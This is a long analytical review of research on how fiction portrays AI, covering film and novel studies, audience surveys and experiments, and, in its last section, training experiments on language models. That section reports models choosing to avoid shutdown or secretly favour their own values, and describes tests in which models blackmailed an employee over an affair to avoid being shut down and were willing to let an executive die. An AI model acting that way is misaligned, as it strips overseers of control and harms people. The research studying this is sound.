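The share of mainstream films with an AI character rose in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, reaching nearly 15% this decade. For seventy years, about half of the AI characters have been villains. Stat Significant attributes the first rise to the success of *Star Wars* and links the second to big-budget series, especially Marvel's superhero films.

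If these results are right, they count against the claims that nearly all fictional AIs turn on people and that films have become more hostile as real AI has advanced. But the article is informal and gives no figure for the model's accuracy. This matters because a classifier that makes many mistakes can produce a steady half even when the films are changing a great deal.

Suppose the true share of villains among AI characters rose from 30% to 70%, and a classifier correctly labelled 75% of villains and 75% of friendly characters. Out of every 100 characters in the early period, it would label 40 as villains, made up of 22.5 of the 30 villains and 17.5 of the 70 friendly characters. In the later period, it would label 60 as villains, made up of 52.5 of the 70 villains and 7.5 of the 30 friendly characters. The measured share would therefore rise by only 20 percentage points, although the true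 share rose by 40.

A less accurate classifier would hide even more of any change between decades. If it were right only half the time, it would report 50% villains in every decade, whatever was in the films. Stat Significant's model is probably much better than that, and the share of villains may well have been steady. But we would also expect poor classification to produce a steady share of around 50%.

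Researchers can correct the measured share of villains if they know how often the classifier is wrong. If *t* is the true share of villains, *s* is the share of villains the classifier recognises and *f* is the share of friendly characters it mistakes for villains, the measured share is *m* = *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*. Rearranging gives *t* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). For example, if the classifier recognises 75% of villains and mistakes 25% of friendly characters for villains, a measured share of 40% means the true share is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25), or 30%.

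The correction fails if the error rates change over time and the researcher uses one set of rates throughout. For example, a model might recognise 90% of villains in summaries of recent films but only 60% in summaries of old ones, because writers describe the old machines differently. If it also mistook 10% of friendly characters for villains, and the true share of villains was always 50%, the measured share would rise from 35% for old films to 50% for recent ones. Two people could detect this by labelling a few hundred randomly chosen summaries from each decade and comparing their answers with the model's.

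The 15% figure is vulnerable to a different error, false positives. Most films have no AI character, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them adds many films to the count. Suppose 8% of films have an AI character, and the model finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags 8% of the others. It would flag 14.6% of all films, and about half of those would have no AI character.

### Thirty-nine novels and a planet called Pandora

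Mistakes like these are easier to see in a smaller study whose author prints them. *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, a master's thesis at Leiden University (Beentjes, 2023), analysed the full text of 39 books. Beentjes began with the 300 works Cave and Dihal had collected, kept the fiction from those years that she could obtain from the Internet Archive, and added five books.

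She wanted to study only sentences about AI. When a sentence contained none of her search terms, a program replaced a noun with a blank and a language model suggested words to fill it. If a suggestion was a living thing, the program kept the sentence, because the original noun might be a machine described as if it were alive. This method let in far too many irrelevant sentences, including "Now, there were screams nearby" and a girl's remark about the age of a prince.

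Beentjes then counted words from two lists of about 70 words each, one related to help and the other to doom. Words from the help list made up at least 0.10% of the text in 27 of the 39 books, while words from the doom list reached that level in only two. She concludes that this kind of fiction uses significantly more words about help than about doom.

The counts are much less informative about AI than they look. The book with the highest share of doom words, *The Ascension Factor*, takes place on a planet called Pandora, and Beentjes had put "Pandora" on the doom list because of the myth of Pandora's box. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", where a computer tortures the last five people alive, the program found four sentences with words from the help list, but none of them describes a helpful machine. In one, a character begs the others to help a man, and in another,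 a monstrous bird has a neck "supporting" its enormous head.

*The Humanoid Touch*, Jack Williamson's later novel about the overprotective robots of "With Folded Hands", is one of the two books with the highest share of help words. The program counts "serve" as a help word, although the story is about the danger of being served by robots.

A comparison with fiction that doesn't involve AI would also have been useful. In detective stories and romances, words about helping are presumably also more common than words about obliterating. If help words are just as common in novels without AI, finding them in novels with AI is no evidence that writers see AI as helpful.

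Beentjes also measured sentiment, using a program called VADER that adds up the positive and negative associations of words. In her table, 34 of the 39 books had more positive than negative words in the selected sentences, though she gives the number as 35 in the text. VADER was built mainly for social media posts and can score fiction wrongly. For example, it gave a negative score to a sentence from *Consider Phlebas* reporting that a search had found no wreckage, damage or bodies.

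Its scores for whole books are even stranger. *Oryx and Crake*, Margaret Atwood's novel about genetic engineering, has the most positively scored ending of all 39 books, although a manufactured plague has killed nearly everyone. The score for *The Stepford Wives*, in which the men of a quiet town replace their wives with obedient, very cheerful robots, never falls below zero. Beentjes treats the five books whose scores never turn negative as the only ones that discuss AI positively throughout, so she classes *The Stepford Wives* as a hopeful story.

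In 27 of the 39 books, the score is lower at the end than at the beginning. This seems unlikely to be chance, because if a rise and a fall were equally likely, so many falls would happen only about one time in a hundred. But many novels open quietly and end with a crisis, so the pattern may have nothing to do with AI.

Beentjes acknowledges most of these errors and recommends that other researchers improve on her method. She still draws general conclusions from her scores because all the books have AI as a subject or theme. That doesn't justify her conclusions, since a program can measure something other than AI in a book about AI.

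### Filling in the blank

Filling in blanks worked badly for Beentjes but can be useful in a more controlled comparison. An earlier project, Living with Machines, used the method on nineteenth-century texts. When researchers removed "machine" from a question about why anyone should say that the machine does not live, a language model suggested "man", "person" and "child". The suggestions showed that the writer had used "machine" where readers would expect a word for a human being.

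In *Estranged Predictions*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2025) tested whether this happens more often in science fiction. They compared 336 works from Gollancz's SF Masterworks series with 700 randomly chosen works of general fiction in English. They blanked out the word "human", "animal" or "machine" in every sentence that contained it, and used the language model RoBERTa to generate its five best guesses for the missing word. Gemini then sorted the guesses into categories. The table shows how often a guess belonged to the same category as the missing word.

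| Missing word | General fiction | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| Animal | 36.5% | 30.8% |
| Machine | 30.2% | 25.8% |

The small difference for "human" could be due to chance. For "machine", the guesses in science fiction were more varied and less often machines, which fits the common view that the genre blurs the boundary between machines and other beings. Comparing two kinds of fiction makes the result more useful than a figure for science fiction alone.

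The effect is small, however. Even in general fiction, about 70% of the guesses for "machine" were something else. The difference between the genres was also slightly larger for animals than for machines, so science fiction may simply contain sentences that are harder to complete. The study's strongest evidence that machines are special is that only the guesses for machines became significantly more varied in science fiction.

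When Liu and colleagues tested the difference between the genres, they treated each sentence as an independent observation. But sentences from one novel resemble each other, so a single book full of thinking machines could contribute hundreds of similar results and make the evidence look stronger than it is. Liu and colleagues also report that Gemini labelled more than 98% of the guesses, but this figure doesn't measure whether the labels were correct. Because they searched for "machine" and not "robot" or "computer", they may have missed many of the stories' AIs, and they included ordinary machinery.

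### What changed and what stayed the same

These studies measure how threatening fictional AI is by characters, passages or words, so their different results don't really contradict each other. Half of AI characters in films are villains, a quarter of the classified passages belong to an antagonist class, and most of the novels have more positive words than negative ones. A film whose robot kills one person in its last minute could count as having a villain, contribute almost nothing to the antagonist class and have a positive score.

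The findings are more consistent about what kind of machine people imagine. Most of the films that Peiro and colleagues name in the institution class, which features presidents and the Soviet Union, are from 1968 to 1983. The rule class consists mainly of films from the late 1990s and early 2000s, in which people live under the control of software. This shift fits with the growth of networked AIs in the Japanese experts' collection and with Hammele's finding that dangerous machines came to rely on cunning and networks. Writers may have updated the machine to match the technology of their day while continuing to make it a villain about half the time. The evidence that they updated it is suggestive at best, since much of the rule class's vocabulary comes from three *Matrix* films.

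The findings conflict on whether the mood of the stories has changed. Stat Significant found no trend in villains, while Hammele's and Osawa's collections show changes in the type of machine that could easily be mistaken for a change in mood. Beentjes's collection can't settle the question because only eight of its 39 books date from before 1980, and five authors or writing teams account for 18 of the 39. Six of those 18 are by Iain M. Banks, who wrote about friendly AIs for most of his career, so a trend in the collection could come from Banks starting to publish in the 1980s.

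### From a collection of stories to the public

Even a perfect count of what writers produced would not measure what people saw. Suppose a studio releases ten films about AI. Nine are friendly and sell a million tickets each, and one is hostile and sells 50 million. The hostile film is only 10% of the films but accounts for about 85% of the tickets. Someone who wants to know which image of AI reached the public should weight each film by its audience, ideally including television repeats and streaming, although those figures are harder to get.

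The audience is also more international than most collections. Peiro and colleagues cite a market report that gives American productions 92.5% of the American market and 69% of the European one, which is a good reason to study Hollywood to learn what Europeans and Americans watch. But cinemas in China and India sold the most tickets in 2019, about 1.7 billion and 1.6 billion, and films from those countries are mostly shown at home. A corpus of English-language fiction could miss most of what audiences there have seen of AI, and Osawa's largely Japanese collection suggests that stories from outside the English-speaking world can portray AI much more favourably.

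Summaries can mislead because they leave out tone. A plain summary of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) describes a deranged general, a nuclear attack and an automatic device that will destroy life on Earth, which sounds like a thriller, but the film is a comedy. A program given only the plot would record a terrifying machine and miss that the audience was laughing at the people who built it. Wikipedia's summaries were also all written this century, however old the film. If an editor calls the computer in a 1950s film an "AI" that "goes rogue", a count of those phrases may reflect how people describe films now more than what audiences noticed then.

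The works that survive are not a fair sample of what people once read and watched. Cheap magazines and paperbacks are easily lost, and the SF Masterworks series contains only what a publisher considered worth reprinting. If old stories about friendly household robots were less likely to last than stories about murderous ones, older fiction would seem more fearful of robots than it was, and an apparent later increase in friendly robots might only reflect better preservation.

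The hardest step is inferring what people believed from what they watched. Stat Significant says that films may or may not reflect public feeling, but later takes a villain in half of the stories to mean that extinction by AI has "the perceived odds of a coin flip". Nearly every murder mystery includes a murder, yet readers don't expect to be murdered themselves, because they know the genre requires one. Film audiences may also understand that an action film needs a villain.

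If film-makers would cast AI as the villain about half the time whether or not the public feared it, the films are almost no evidence of fear. A change would be more informative, particularly if AI villains became more common while other kinds of villain did not. A researcher could compare how often AIs, aliens and human scientists are villains in the same films, then look for surveys about fear of AI from the same years. If fear rose before the films changed, writers may have been responding to it. If it rose afterwards, the films might have contributed, though news about real AI could explain both changes.

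## Surveys and experiments on audiences

Suppose a woman has seen every *Terminator* film and is afraid of AI. The films may have frightened her, or she may like them because she already feared machines, or she may be afraid because her employer has started replacing her colleagues with software. Researchers can ask people whether they get their picture of AI from fiction, and can compare the views of keen viewers with those of other people. Only an experiment that assigns stories at random can show whether the stories change anyone's mind.

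### What people have heard and what worries them

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. It presented the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories as eight short statements. The statement for uprising, for example, was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, then rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely it was. The table counts only answers in the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

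| Idea | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The best-known films are about AI uprisings, but more respondents had heard of obsolescence than of uprising, and more were concerned about it. We can't tell how many were thinking of unemployment, because the statement about obsolescence mistakenly mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs.

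The figures for alienation, the fear that people will prefer AI's company to one another's, are harder to explain by exposure to stories. Only 20% had heard the idea, yet 51% were concerned about it, so at least 31% were worried by an idea they did not remember hearing before.

Cave and colleagues also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, most often Spielberg's *A.I.* These answers don't show how much films shaped people's ideas of AI. Someone may picture a robot because of a film she has forgotten, or name *The Terminator* even though her ideas came from elsewhere.

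American respondents gave fiction more credit when researchers asked about it directly. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 people in the spring of 2020 that asked where they got their information about AI. Respondents could choose more than one source, and 572 chose the news, 560 (nearly half the sample) chose entertainment and 475 chose social sources. Even so, only 228 said that AI could take over the world, compared with 624 who said it could replace human jobs.

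Both surveys predate ChatGPT. By 2025 many people had used an AI system, and the fears they reported to pollsters were mostly about ordinary life. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of about 5,000 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected an improvement. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 77% worried that somebody would use AI to cause political chaos and 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently. About four in ten Americans told YouGov the same year that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

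Some of these fears have well-known counterparts in fiction. Workers lose their jobs in *R.U.R.*, and the hero of *Her* prefers a program to people. More people worried about political chaos from faked videos and automated propaganda than about unemployment, although such chaos is much rarer in the famous films. Fewer worried about extinction, which the films made famous. The polls used different questions, so the exact order may not mean much, but people who took their fears straight from *The Terminator* would probably have answered differently.

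Even a fear that matches a film may have come from somewhere else. People would worry about their jobs in 2025 whether or not they had seen a play about robot workers. The word "AI" is also too broad for most of these questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) argues that researchers usually treat AI as one thing when they should ask about particular uses. Someone may be happy for software to check her scan for cancer but unhappy for it to assess her benefits claim, so she has no good answer when asked whether AI worries her.

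### Do people who watch more science fiction think differently?

Nader and colleagues expected people who used entertainment as a source of information to be more likely to believe what films show, but found them no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. These people were somewhat more likely to think that it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news as a source.

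People's opinions of the films mattered more than whether they learned from them. The percentages below, calculated from the paper's counts, compare respondents who agreed that entertainment depicts AI realistically with those who disagreed, excluding those who were neutral.

| Belief | Entertainment is realistic | Entertainment is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
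| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic, not pessimistic, about AI's future | 83% | 64% |

The paper describes people who found entertainment realistic as nearly four times more likely to imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI than people who did not. Four is the ratio of the odds, which were 153 to 208 in the first group and 23 to 126 in the second. By percentage, the first group was a little under three times as likely to say yes.

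The two groups differ even less clearly on whether robots will take over the world. The paper reports a p-value of .005, which would mean that chance alone produces a difference at least this large in about one in 200 surveys. Comparing only these two groups gives a p-value of about .19, or roughly one in five. The published value may come from a test that also included the neutral respondents. Either way, the table is weak evidence that believing in films makes people expect a robot takeover.

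People in this survey who found the films realistic were also more optimistic about AI, which doesn't fit well with the claim that fiction makes people fear it. But this doesn't show that the films made them optimistic. Someone who already expects to befriend a machine may find *Her* realistic for that reason. Younger people and men were also more optimistic, and if they also found the films more realistic, age and sex could explain part of the difference.

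### Killer robots by another name

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on whether science fiction affects opinion about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons killer robots, and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. Young and Carpenter describe the experiment in Good Authority, an outlet for political scientists. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, some of whom read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. They also asked respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, to bring science fiction to mind, and the other half answered it afterwards.

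Neither change had a significant effect on the whole sample. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for the campaign was about the same whether or not the question used the phrase "killer robots". She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people and that campaigners have not manufactured the fear.

Respondents who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than the rest. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned them their viewing. In the experiment, however, asking about films first strengthened the keenest viewers' opposition. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong but give no figure in their summary. They measured opinions within a single survey, so we don't know whether the effect lasted.

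The finding about fans deserves some caution. When researchers find no effect in the whole sample and then look for one in parts of it, the chance of a false positive rises with every group they examine. A second experiment that recruited only keen viewers would be a much better test.

The lack of an overall effect is also less conclusive than it sounds. If half the public opposes these weapons, an experiment that splits 1,000 people into two equal groups can reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points, but it would often miss a shift of four or five points, which could still decide a close vote. Young and Carpenter also didn't show participants any fiction. They tested the effect of reminding people of science fiction rather than the effect of growing up with it. Most American adults have known about the Terminator for years, so two words in a questionnaire may add nothing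 to what they already imagine.

### Experiments with a story or a film

In 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel tested whether reading a short story could make a humanlike robot seem less eerie. They were studying the uncanny valley, the idea that robots become more likeable as they look more human, until they look almost but not quite convincing and suddenly seem eerie. Their 75 participants met the Telenoid, a pale robot with a human face and stumps for limbs. Appel, Krause and colleagues report in *Meaning Through Fiction* that people who had read a short story about the robot found it less eerie than people who had read a factual leaflet. The story readers also saw the robot as more human, which seemed to account for the difference. The experiment measured reactions to a first meeting, but a robot can seem less strange or more annoying after a month in the house.

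For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 young adults, 41 of them women, to watch one of two full-length films from the summer of 2012. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which a retired jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview a man who claims to have built a time machine. Both films are about the same length and feature a fantastic invention, so any difference between the groups probably came from the robot and its story.

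People who saw *Robot and Frank* came away with a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot is. Those with a clearer idea also connected such robots more closely with themselves, and those who made that connection were more willing to buy or use one. The results were similar two weeks later, and few other experiments on AI fiction have checked whether effects last.

Only the first link in that chain is fully experimental. Appel and colleagues chose who saw the robot film, but they did not choose who felt a connection with robots. A student who loved gadgets might both feel the connection and want the product, whatever film she saw. The groups were also too small to reliably detect subtle effects. With 56 people, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. For the heights of adult men, that is roughly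 five centimetres. The experiment would probably not detect a shift in attitudes a third as large, though such a shift could matter a great deal across millions of viewers.

Both experiments used stories that made a robot more acceptable. *Robot and Frank* is an affectionate film, so we can infer little from it about how *The Terminator* affects viewers. A frightening film could have the opposite effect, or it could have hardly any because the audience knows the genre.

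Some evidence suggests that audiences trust fantastic stories less than realistic ones. Appel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people read stories containing true and false claims, then used some of the false ones to answer a general knowledge quiz. When David Rapp and colleagues (2014) moved the claims into a fantasy setting, readers still used them, but less often than after a story with a familiar setting. If this applies to stories about AI, one about a hospital's faulty software might mislead people more than one about a war with robots, because they would have less reason to doubt it.

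Obozintsev, in a thesis at the University of Delaware, tested descriptions of AI instead of stories. One description, which combined good news about the technology with a warning that it could open Pandora's box, made people's emotions more positive. The descriptions had no other detectable effect on feelings or opinions. Participants still mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment when they responded in their own words. So people can readily bring up these images when asked, even if a new message about AI doesn't change their opinions.

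### Films, research and laws since 2017

Films could influence the people who fund research or write laws, whatever their effect on ordinary viewers. In *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, Mateo Sanguino (2025) looks for this influence in yearly totals. The Pygmalion effect is the tendency of expectations to come true, and psychologists first used the term for pupils who did better because their teachers expected them to. Mateo Sanguino suggests that films raise expectations of AI and that research and laws follow.

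One researcher counted 415 films about AI and 484,537 research papers, and found that the yearly numbers since 1950 rise together closely (R² = 0.843, where 1 would be a perfect fit to a straight line). This is weak evidence of influence, because almost any two things that grew over those decades will correlate, including AI films and air passengers. The pattern also disappears from 2017 to 2024, when annual papers rose from 21,175 to 51,246 while films went from 17 to 15, with a peak of 28 in 2019. The correlation for those years is about −0.5.

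Mateo Sanguino also ran a Granger test, which checks whether one series of numbers helps predict another. To test whether films help predict laws, a researcher first predicts each year's laws from the laws of earlier years. He then adds the films of earlier years and checks whether the predictions improve by more than chance would explain. If they do, films are said to "Granger-cause" laws.

The test's name is misleading, because something can help predict an event without causing it. The number of people carrying umbrellas in the morning helps predict rain in the afternoon, because people take umbrellas when rain is forecast. Films and laws could be related in a similar way. A breakthrough such as ChatGPT might lead a studio to make a film and a parliament to draft a law, and the film might be finished first. Mateo Sanguino accepts that the test does not establish true causation, but still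 concludes that films have a quick and lasting predictive effect on laws.

His own figures don't support even that. For films and laws one year apart, he reports a test statistic of 7.66 and a p-value of .0056. Repeating the calculation with the yearly totals printed in the paper shows that 7.66 comes from using laws to predict films. Using films to predict laws gives a statistic of about 0.18 and a p-value of about .68, so the previous year's films are almost no help. The two-year result is also reversed, and in the direction he describes its p-value is about .28. He probably entered the two columns in the wrong order, since common software for this test checks whether the second column predicts the first.

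Eight years would be too few in any case. A test that uses data from the previous two years can't include the first two, which have no earlier data. That leaves six years to estimate the five numbers in the longer equation, so it could fit almost any data.

The paper's survey is an open poll on a Spanish newspaper's website, in which 75% of 4,883 votes supported the view that the European Union's AI law is necessary for ethical and safe use. It doesn't fill the gap, because anyone could vote and the poll did not ask about films.

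Individual cases can be more informative than yearly totals, because they sometimes leave a record of who did what. *Dark Territory* (2016), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes one such case. In June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked his most senior general whether something like that could happen. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

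This is good evidence that a film can affect policy, because Reagan asked his question after seeing the film and officials did their work after he asked. The film also served as a source of hypotheses, since the directive rested on what specialists found when they checked. In 2023 President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, a few months before he signed an order on AI safety. His deputy chief of staff said the film had given Biden more to worry about. But Biden was already concerned about AI and his staff were already working on it, so the order would probably have been much the same without the film.

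### Too frightened, or not frightened enough?

Critics complain that AI fiction makes people too afraid. Cave and colleagues warn that exaggerated fears could keep hospitals from adopting systems that improve diagnosis, or lead to rules that stifle useful products. Critics also make the opposite complaint, that fiction makes real dangers seem unserious, because a person who hears a warning about AI thinks of the Terminator.

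Researchers have tested the first complaint more than the second, though mostly indirectly. Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" in a survey did not make the American public more hostile to them, and people who learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover. The small experiments with a story and a film made people more accepting of robots. However, keen science fiction viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and reminding them of films strengthened their opposition. Science fiction seems unlikely to have a large effect on everybody, but nobody in these studies was shown a frightening film about AI and questioned afterwards.

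The evidence for the second complaint is mostly anecdotal. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of what patients and the public think about AI in health care, one participant remembers first hearing of AI through Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which made them think of it as "a fantasy world". This is the reaction the critics have in mind, but we can't judge from one person's memory how common it is.

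The killer robots experiment also bears on this complaint. If the phrase made the danger seem silly, opposition to the weapons should have fallen, and it did not. Both complaints could still be right. If the phrase frightened one person in ten and made another one in ten laugh, the average would not move. Researchers could check for this by asking the same people before and after they hear the phrase, instead of comparing averages.

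A milder complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people across three experiments. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People may take headlines more seriously than films because headlines are news, so the result doesn't rule out that a film would make the subject seem like a joke.

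This would not be expensive to test. Researchers could give several thousand people the same factual account of the attack on Hugging Face and add a picture from *The Terminator* for half of them, chosen at random. Another group could watch the film a few days before reading the account. Everyone would then say how serious they thought the attack was and what, if anything, the government should do about it. They would answer the same questions again a month later.

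## Experiments on AI models that learn from stories

Researchers have begun to train copies of a language model on text that describes AI in different ways and compare how the copies behave. Most of these experiments mix fiction with other writing about AI, so their results apply more to descriptions of AI in general than to films and novels.

### How a model comes to play an AI

Developers usually train a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers train it on sample conversations and reward the responses they want, until it usually answers as a helpful assistant.

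A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any text in a suitable style. Suppose the text begins, "The captain told the ship's computer that she would switch it off at midnight. The computer replied". Computers in many stories resist being switched off, so a refusal or a threat is a fairly likely continuation. Now suppose the text begins, "You are an AI that manages a company's email", and later mentions that an engineer will shut the AI down at five o'clock. The model has to predict what an AI would do next, and the same stories may affect its prediction, but now the company's software might send whatever email the model writes.

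A model can also apply to itself something it learned only as a fact about AI. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes how researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. To do this, it had to connect the two facts and apply them to itself.

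### Self-fulfilling misalignment

If a model can learn that it speaks German from a sentence, it might learn that it deceives people from a thousand stories. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, which he posted under the name TurnTrout. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that descriptions of misaligned AI in the training data make the resulting model less aligned. Part of the idea appeared earlier, in a 2022 essay by a writer called Janus, which described language models as simulators that produce characters and influenced later experiments.

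Turner was at least as worried about blog posts and research papers as about films. He points out that much of the misbehaviour researchers have found in AI models closely matches what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions. He told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

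It is hard to say how much fiction about AI a typical model learns from. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) studied Dolma, a public collection of more than three trillion tokens. They trained a program to rate passages for narrative features, such as conflict and how far the reader sees events through a character's eyes, and applied it to about 13 million passages. Reddit posts and old books from Project Gutenberg scored high on both features, while Wikipedia scored low.

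These ratings can't be used to estimate how much of the collection is narrative, because Johnson and colleagues deliberately oversampled narrative text. Even in that sample, the average scores for characters' viewpoints, thoughts and emotions were close to the bottom of the scale, so most web text is probably nothing like a novel. The researchers did not count stories about AI or test whether narrative affects how a model behaves.

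### The same model with different reading

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the main controlled test. The team, led by a small group, Geodesic Research, and independent of the large AI companies, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns) and learned from about 550 billion tokens. The models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

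The first of four models learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable mentions of other intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. This removed about 9% of the text from the main stage of pretraining, and the team repeated some of the remaining text to replace it. The third and fourth models learned from ordinary web text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's documents described AIs that chose a misaligned action, while the fourth's described AIs that considered such an action but chose an aligned one.

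To score the models, the team wrote 4,174 short scenarios with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Each offered an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or get something else useful for many different goals. In one scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the new system loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. A model's misalignment score is the percentage of scenarios in which it picked the misaligned action.

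The invented documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether the models would apply the lesson to situations the documents didn't cover. For two of the models in the table, the team added the documents only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining. The last column gives scores after post-training, with a prompt telling the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

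| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

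The documents about aligned AIs had by far the clearest effect. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The difference was still large after post-training, although post-training made the best model noticeably worse.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Adding them throughout pretraining raised the score on the article questions by only six points and made no real difference on the textbook questions. Both scores are hard to interpret because a model choosing at random would score 50%. Adding the documents at the end raised the score to 73.5%, which is far too high to be explained by random choice. This is the study's best evidence that a model can learn misaligned choices from descriptions of AI.

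Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. They don't claim to understand this fully, and they can't explain why the model's answers improved during the last part of pretraining, when it was still training on the same kind of documents.

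The effect of removing discussion of AI is also less certain than it appears in the table. The filter removed favourable and neutral discussion as well as hostile stories, so we can't tell which of these made the unfiltered model worse. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position. The team presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. This bias could account for part of the gap between 45% and 31%.

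Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, which was too much for the team to train every version several times from different random starting points. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance in a single run. Like Gemini in *SciFi-Benchmark*, the models answered multiple-choice questions and took no actions.

### Was it the fiction?

The invented documents in the main experiment included research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots. The results therefore can't show whether a novel about a treacherous computer has the same effect as a news report about one.

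The team also tested hopeful fiction separately. One model learned from 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another learned from 28,872 stories about a virtuous being that had a made-up symbol instead of a name. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the documents in the main experiment.

Tice and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Much of a story is about scenery and other characters, so a model gets fewer examples of AI behaviour from each page. The good AIs in the stories also rarely faced decisions like those in the test, and a small model may fail to apply a lesson about loyalty on a raft to a question about copying itself to another computer. The main documents also had an advantage because the team wrote them about the same kinds of danger as the test questions.

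The second collection did help when the team told the model to act as the being with the made-up symbol. In that role, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. But the team had also removed most discussion of AI from this model's training data, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

These tests used stories about good AIs, so they don't show how stories about hostile AIs would affect a model. To find out, researchers could write the same events as both short stories and news reports, then add each version to a different model's training data, with the same number of examples of AI behaviour in both. If only the news reports changed a model's behaviour, there would be less reason to blame fiction such as films. A third version with human villains would show whether it matters that the villain is an AI.

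### What Anthropic says about Claude

Anthropic has blamed fiction more directly than the independent researchers have. In 2025 the company published tests that placed models from several developers in fictional workplace scenarios. In the best-known one, an AI with access to a company's email finds emails showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Fortune (2025) reported that in another version most of the models were willing to let an executive die, though Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived".

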